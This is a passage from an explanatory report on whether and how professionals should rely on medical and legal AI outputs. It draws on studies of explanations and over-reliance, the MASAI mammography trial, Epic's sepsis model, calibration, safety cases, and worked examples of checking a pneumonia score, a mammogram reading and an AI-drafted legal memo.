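A written explanation can persuade people when a picture would not. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. An AI system suggested a finding for each X-ray and was right 70% of the time. It gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heat map for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for 20. A network trained on radiologists' reports wrote the text.

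Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the four conditions. A heat map that has little effect alone may therefore still be worth showing beside text, perhaps because it prompts the reader to look at the image again.

Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Correct explanations helped people when the suggested finding was right, but misled them into agreeing with it when it was wrong. For example, a written explanation might accurately describe a shadow and its location but attribute it to the wrong disease. Improving the text therefore makes the system safer only if readers can still see when the conclusion doesn't follow.

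Lay users also check the evidence less often when they have an explanation to read. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) describes an experiment in which non-experts judged factual claims with the help of an AI system's verdict and could open the evidence behind it. They relied on the evidence under every condition, but opened it less often when the system also gave a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed thin or flawed, but this does not protect them from a wrong explanation that reads well.

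Nobody seems to have tested lay users and physicians on the same written explanations, and these two experiments are too different to show which group is easier to mislead. The clinicians could look at the X-ray and the lay users could open a source, but a patient who receives a letter about a scan usually can do neither. A hospital should therefore test the patient's version of an explanation on patients instead of relying on results from doctors.

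Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a language model's displayed reasoning resembles human thought and so makes people more willing to defer to it. They want developers to discourage users from asking models for reasons at all. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and its argument goes too far. In the radiology experiment mentioned earlier, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help physicians judge whether an answer was right. A better precaution is to display the scan or the source next to the text.

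### Do people catch the errors of a model they can read?

Deep networks' explanations often fail to expose errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that people can read would solve this problem. In four experiments, about 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

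The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about an apartment. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

People who saw the two-fact model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The model priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because of the bathrooms. People who could see the $350,000 weight on bathrooms corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

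Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected errors better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model. Kraft and colleagues' sleep professionals likewise did well when they scored first and checked afterwards. Both results suggest users should form their own view before seeing the output, at least when there is time.

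These findings weaken one argument for readable models, that a professional who can see the reasoning will notice when it goes wrong. They don't affect the claim that the reasons are true of the model, which is what a refused applicant needs from a lender. They also don't conflict with the discovery of the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, because experts found it by studying the whole model before anyone used it, with plenty of time and a reason to look for faults. An emergency doctor with two minutes for a patient works in conditions closer to those of the people pricing apartments.

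The comparison is limited because the participants were not professionals and a list of weights doesn't explain why a third bathroom should add as much as the first. A model-based system that states its medical premises might make it easier for a doctor to spot a false one. This has yet to be tested, and the lung cancer experiment provides no evidence either way because it did not separate the effect of the model's explanation from the effect of its prediction.

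A hospital shouldn't assume that doctors catch more errors with a readable model until it has measured this. The earlier comparison of two pneumonia models included the assumption that doctors would catch more wrong measurements with the additive model than with the network. If a trial showed no difference, the hospital would lose that reason to prefer the additive model, but it could still use the model to find harmful patterns in advance.

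### A test plan for a chest X-ray network

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether emergency doctors should see explanations alongside the output of a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The numbers below are invented but realistic.

The hospital recruits about 100 emergency doctors, with help from other hospitals, because emergency doctors will be the ones using the network. Each doctor reads 60 scans: 20 alone, 20 with the network's output, and 20 with the output and an explanation. The order is random, and each scan appears equally often under each condition. At two minutes a scan, this takes two hours, which the doctors can split into two sessions.

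**Cases.** The network is right about 42 of the scans and wrong about 18, so each set of 20 contains six errors. The errors are real and include both missed pneumonia and false alarms, and the explanations are the ones the real product generates. A panel of radiologists determines the correct answers from later scans and the patients' records. The network may be wrong much less often in practice, but one error in 20 would be too few to learn much about how doctors handle errors, and with ten the doctors would learn to ignore the network.

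The scans that doctors read without the network's output show how often they would make its mistakes anyway. If doctors make the same mistake on 25% of the scans the network gets wrong when they read alone, and on 50% when they see its output, the output is responsible for about half of the matching mistakes they make with it.

**Measures and pass marks.** The hospital fixes these before the test begins.

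| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Wrong outputs followed | Fewer with the explanation than without it, with the whole 95% confidence interval on the side of improvement |
| Right outputs rejected | At most 5 percentage points more with the explanation, even at the unfavourable end of the interval |
| Correct decisions, adjusted to the hospital's real mix of cases | More with the output and explanation than when doctors work alone |
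| Confidence in wrong decisions | No higher with the explanation than without it |
| Time for each scan | A median of two minutes or less |

With 100 doctors, the hospital gets 600 responses to wrong outputs under each condition. Answers from the same doctor, or about the same scan, tend to be alike. If this increases the variance by half, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong outputs that doctors follow. With ten doctors, the margin of error would be about ±22 points, so the test could easily miss a large benefit or harm.

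Whether 5 points is the right limit on rejecting right outputs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the network is right for 900 of every 1,000 patients, a 10-point fall in wrong outputs followed prevents 10 mistakes, while a 5-point rise in right outputs rejected causes 45. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong output does at least four and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A hospital that considers the two mistakes equally bad should set the limit at about 1 point, and would need many more doctors to test it.

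Results for individual doctors will be unreliable because each doctor sees only six wrong outputs. A doctor who tends to follow half of wrong outputs could, by chance, follow anywhere from one to five of the six. The hospital can compare larger groups, such as junior and senior doctors, and give more cases to anyone whose results look worrying.

A few false explanations are also worth including. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes making them by shuffling the factors in an explanation so that each carries another factor's contribution. For X-rays, the equivalent is a heat map from another patient. If doctors do as well with the false explanations as with the real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. The hospital should do this only with past cases and tell the doctors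 afterwards.

A risk score needs different test cases, because one patient's death or survival can't show that a 2.5% risk was wrong. The tester can plant an error with a known effect, such as the misleading oxygen reading suggested earlier, and see who notices. A lender can test loan officers the same way by planting a false debt figure. If the hospital is choosing between a network and an interpretable model, it should put both through the same test.

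Doctors may behave differently with real patients, as suggested by the 45 emergency physicians who didn't change their diagnoses. After installing the network, the hospital should keep recording what doctors decide before and after they see the output, and check a sample of those decisions against what later happened to the patients.

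## Deciding whether to pass on an output that cannot be fully explained

A doctor may have an output from an accurate deep network but no explanation of it that passes the tests described earlier. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether the network's good test results are enough to justify passing the output on to a patient.

### The case for relying on tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not give up accuracy for the sake of an explanation where medicine knows little about the causes. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) summarizes London's argument that less accurate systems harm patients and that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar position in 2021. Boris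 Babic did too, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* includes his comparison with prescription drugs, which patients take without knowing how they act on the body because they trust the process that checked them.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

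The comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. An accuracy test measures whether predictions are right but, unlike a drug trial, doesn't measure what happens to patients. A model's accuracy also depends on the local patients and on how staff record their data, whereas a tablet contains the same dose in every hospital. The comparison therefore supports relying on AI systems that researchers have tested as thoroughly as drugs and in the places that use them.

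Reading the model trained on the pneumonia data revealed the danger of the asthma rule without harming anyone. Supporters of validation can say the mistake would have been to use the model to decide who could stay at home, since nobody had validated it for that decision. They are right, but validating it directly would have meant sending asthmatic patients home and recording how many died.

### The MASAI mammography trial

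The best evidence for using AI without a full explanation comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but the procedure did not require anyone to know why it had marked them.

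The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The researchers decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in January 2026:

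| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but the interval also allows for an 18% increase. The gain in sensitivity is better established. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises earlier analyses, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

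None of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The trial took place in one country, with one version of one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one and found that the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The newer version may well be better, but it would send a different set of mammograms to a second radiologist.

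MASAI measured what radiologists and the AI system achieved together, which matters because an accurate system doesn't always make its users more accurate. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Buijsman cites an experiment in which recruiters did worse with an AI system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

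Buijsman concludes that even people who care only about results should usually want explanations, since users need them to judge when to follow a system. He concedes that the explanations tested so far have mostly made little difference. The evidence better supports testing the user and the system together, as MASAI did. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, add that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If doctors ignore an accurate system because they can't understand it, a trial of doctors using it will show that too.

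### How many devices have evidence of this kind

Very few AI devices have been through a trial like MASAI. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

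A search like this misses unregistered studies, and software that only measures an organ on a scan may not need a trial that counts deaths. The comparison with drugs still fails for most of these devices. A doctor can't infer from FDA authorisation that anyone has measured a device's effect on patients, so a hospital has to ask the supplier for that evidence.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), reports that it missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of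 patients. Of those alerts, 12% were right. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the model's AUC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore partly learned to predict what doctors had already noticed. When the Michigan researchers removed the scores produced after a clinician had acted, much of the model's apparent accuracy disappeared.

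Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version of the model was a form of logistic regression, not a deep network. It was readable in principle, but it was proprietary. They say that its use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to the failure. A doctor who saw antibiotics on a list of its inputs might have suspected that it was recognising patients already under treatment. Testing measured the failure, but a readable model could have given hospitals a reason to test sooner.

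Good results at one hospital may not carry over to the next. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic replaced it with a model made of many decision trees, which each hospital tunes on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested the new version at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or send its staff too many false alarms.

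### What accuracy alone lets a clinician say

Suppose a system screens 1,000 people for a disease that 2% of them have, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, but only 18 of the 116 it flags have the disease, about one in six. The doctor can tell a flagged patient that most people with this result do not have the disease and that another test is needed to find out. It would be wrong to tell the patient that they have a 90% chance of having it.

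An average accuracy figure doesn't settle a single case, as critics of relying on accuracy point out, but an explanation usually doesn't either. Even a completely transparent disease model gives a probability based on a group of patients. It is more useful to ask which group the accuracy figure describes. A system could be right for 90% of patients overall, but for 95% of those in the largest group, who make up nine-tenths of the total, and only 45% of the rest.

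Validation reveals errors in a smaller group only if someone counts that group's results separately. An explanation can help identify which groups to count. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays partly from the letters marking the patient's right or left side. A hospital that knew this would test the network on scans with different markings.

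### Whether people are owed reasons

Some philosophers hold that people are owed reasons for decisions about them, even accurate ones. Without reasons, a person can't easily contest a mistake or plan how to get a better result. Buijsman notes that publishing a system's purpose, performance and biases lets people object to its use in general, but gives them little help in challenging a particular decision.

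This argument is strong for a refused loan. The lender's rule creates the result, and the applicant has no other way to learn what counted against them. A diagnosis is different because it is true or false whatever the system's reasons were, and a patient who doubts it can have another test. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which the public put accuracy ahead of explanation in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanation more in areas such as criminal justice. Public preference doesn't settle what an individual patient is owed. A patient choosing between treatments still needs the medical reasons for each one, which the doctor can often give without knowing how the network works.

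### Other support for an unexplained output

A calibrated measure of uncertainty can help people decide whether to pass on an output they cannot fully explain. If a risk score is calibrated, about 25 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 2.5% die. Among 2,000 past patients with scores near 2.5%, a hospital should therefore expect about 50 deaths, though the number would usually vary between 36 and 64 by chance. If 90 had died, the score would be too low, and the hospital should correct it before any doctor relies on it.

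The system should also warn the doctor when a case is unlike those it was tested on. A program can easily detect an unusual age, a missing measurement or a new type of scanner, but not a rare condition that nobody has entered in the record, so the doctor also needs a list of the kinds of patients the tests left out.

Before doctors see any scores, the hospital can run the system on current patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes. If the results are good, the hospital can then test how well doctors perform when they use the system.

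Monitoring has to continue while the system is in use. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model for intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. If the hospital changed its arrangements for such visits, the predictions could become wrong without any change to the software. Deaths within 30 days take a month to count, so the hospital should also watch for sudden changes in the inputs and in the share of patients flagged. It should decide in advance when to switch the system off and who has the authority to do so. Agyei (2026) warns in *Beyond the algorithm* that responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly assigned.

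### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built part of one for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient remains at risk of complications such as pneumonia.

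The main claim was that the network's predictions were timely. Jia and colleagues divided it into smaller claims about the data, the choice of model, its training and its testing, and attached evidence to them:

- **Choice of model.** The network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They judged the gain large enough to give up a readable model.
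- **Training.** They traced a wrong prediction for one patient back to the training cases that had influenced it most. Some were patients whose tubes doctors had removed and then had to replace. They left such patients out of the training data.
- **Medical sense.** A feature attribution averaged over the whole dataset ranked sedation and oxygen supply among the most important inputs, as doctors would expect. Ethnicity and gender had almost no influence.
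- **Stability.** For one patient, at least five inputs had to change before the prediction did.

The format makes gaps easy to see. Jia and colleagues marked the claims about data and software quality as undeveloped, and said that one patient was not enough to show stability. The evidence that the network makes medical sense is also weaker than it looks, because an attribution can match doctors' expectations without accurately reflecting how the network works. Jia and colleagues state that the whole argument does not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be needed. A hospital would have to add claims about accuracy on its own patients, how doctors respond to wrong predictions, and monitoring.

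### Four possible decisions

The organisation should answer the first two questions below before it introduces a system. The professional answers the last two for each output and checks whether the tests covered this kind of case.

1. Can the professional meet every legal duty while relying on the output? If not, do not use it. A lender that can't find out the true reasons for a network's refusals has to stop here.
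2. Have tests shown that this version of the system is accurate enough for this decision, in cases like this one? If not, use the output only to prompt a human assessment, and make sure that people the system doesn't flag still get the attention they would have had without it. If the hospital or firm can't ensure that, or the false alarms would take up too much time, do not use it.
3. Can the professional confirm the output from evidence that doesn't depend on the system? If so, pass it on after confirming it. If the evidence points the other way, treat the output as a prompt to look further.
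4. If nobody can confirm it, would acting on the output do less harm than deciding without it, counting its errors? If so, pass it on and state how often it is wrong. If not, use it only as a prompt.

A clinic without an eye specialist could make the first kind of decision, passing the output on directly, when it screens for diabetic eye disease. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people in which an automatic system detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, with no specialist checking its results. A false alarm sends the patient to an unnecessary specialist appointment, but without the system many patients might not have been screened.

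Buijsman gives good examples of using AI only as a prompt. One system suggests tests that would help determine whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctors base their diagnosis on the results. In another example, an insurer automatically pays claims that score well and sends the rest to an employee who assesses them without AI help, so every refusal is based on a person's reasons. The employee may still guess that a claim did not score well, so the insurer should mix in some that did and check whether employees treat them the same way.

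The professional should keep a record of the decision, whatever it is. Sánchez relays advice that clinicians should note why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and that the reason must go beyond the fact that the system produced it.

### The pneumonia score

Suppose the emergency department's network estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days at 2.5%, below the 3% limit for considering treatment at home. The hospital has checked against its own records that the score is calibrated. But many of the patients in those records were treated in hospital, so the records can't establish the risk of going home, and the doctor can't confirm that risk by examining the patient.

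The hospital should therefore use the score only to prompt an assessment until a trial has tested sending patients home based on it. A low score means the patient may be suitable for home treatment, but it must never replace the usual examination. The doctor then checks the oxygen reading, the patient's other illnesses and whether anyone can help at home, and sets the score aside if the patient has asthma or belongs to a group the tests did not include. If the score is high, the doctor examines the patient more closely.

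The doctor could tell the patient, "A computer program suggested that you might not need a hospital bed. I've examined you, your oxygen is normal without extra help, and your sister can stay with you, so I think you can go home." The doctor should also say which symptoms mean the patient must come back. Quoting 2.5% as the risk of going home would be wrong. If a trial later shows that patients sent home with low scores do well, the doctor can pass on the figure from that trial.

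### The mammogram

A screening clinic has good evidence for using the AI system tested in the MASAI trial if it uses the same version in a similar way, with similar radiologists. It should still check the system on its own mammograms first. A radiologist can look at any area the system marks, so the clinic should pass the result on after independent confirmation.

The confirmation is independent only if the radiologist forms their own view. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than in real use, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. If radiologists look at each image before seeing the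 AI's marks, the effect should shrink further. A clinic that adds this step should check that it still gets the time savings seen in the MASAI trial.

If the radiologist agrees that an area is suspicious, the woman returns for more tests. If the radiologist sees nothing but the AI score is 10, a second radiologist reads the image. The examination feels the same to the woman with or without AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so the clinic has to tell her that it uses AI.

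A letter calling a woman back should say that a radiologist, helped by a computer program, saw an area that needs another look, and that most women who return for tests do not have cancer. In MASAI's interim results, the clinics called back 22 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and found about six cancers. A letter reporting a clear result should say that screening misses some cancers and that she should see a doctor if she notices a change. About one in 650 women in the AI group had an interval cancer.

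### The legal memo

A lawyer asks a language model whether a client should accept a $40,000 offer to settle a claim. The model drafts a memo that cites five court rulings, concludes that the other side was negligent and puts the chance of winning at 70%. Different parts of the memo call for different decisions about whether to pass them on.

The lawyer looks up the five decisions. Suppose four satisfy the citation checks described earlier, so the lawyer can pass on the points they support. The fifth is not in the legal databases, so the lawyer deletes it and checks whether the conclusion still holds without it. The lawyer also searches for decisions that favour the other side, because the memo may have left them out.

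Nothing in the decisions confirms the 70% figure, and nobody has measured how often the model's estimates are right for claims like this one. The lawyer should treat it only as a reason to make their own estimate from the evidence, the witnesses and the results of similar cases. If that estimate is much lower, it's worth rereading the file, but the lawyer shouldn't average the two figures.

The lawyer should tell the client that an AI tool helped draft the memo and that the lawyer has checked every decision it cites. The advice on the offer should be the lawyer's own, with reasons the client can question, such as a witness who may not be believed or a court that rarely awards more than $50,000 for such an injury. If the lawyer can't give reasons of that kind, the lawyer should tell the client that the chance of winning is uncertain and leave the 70% out of the letter.
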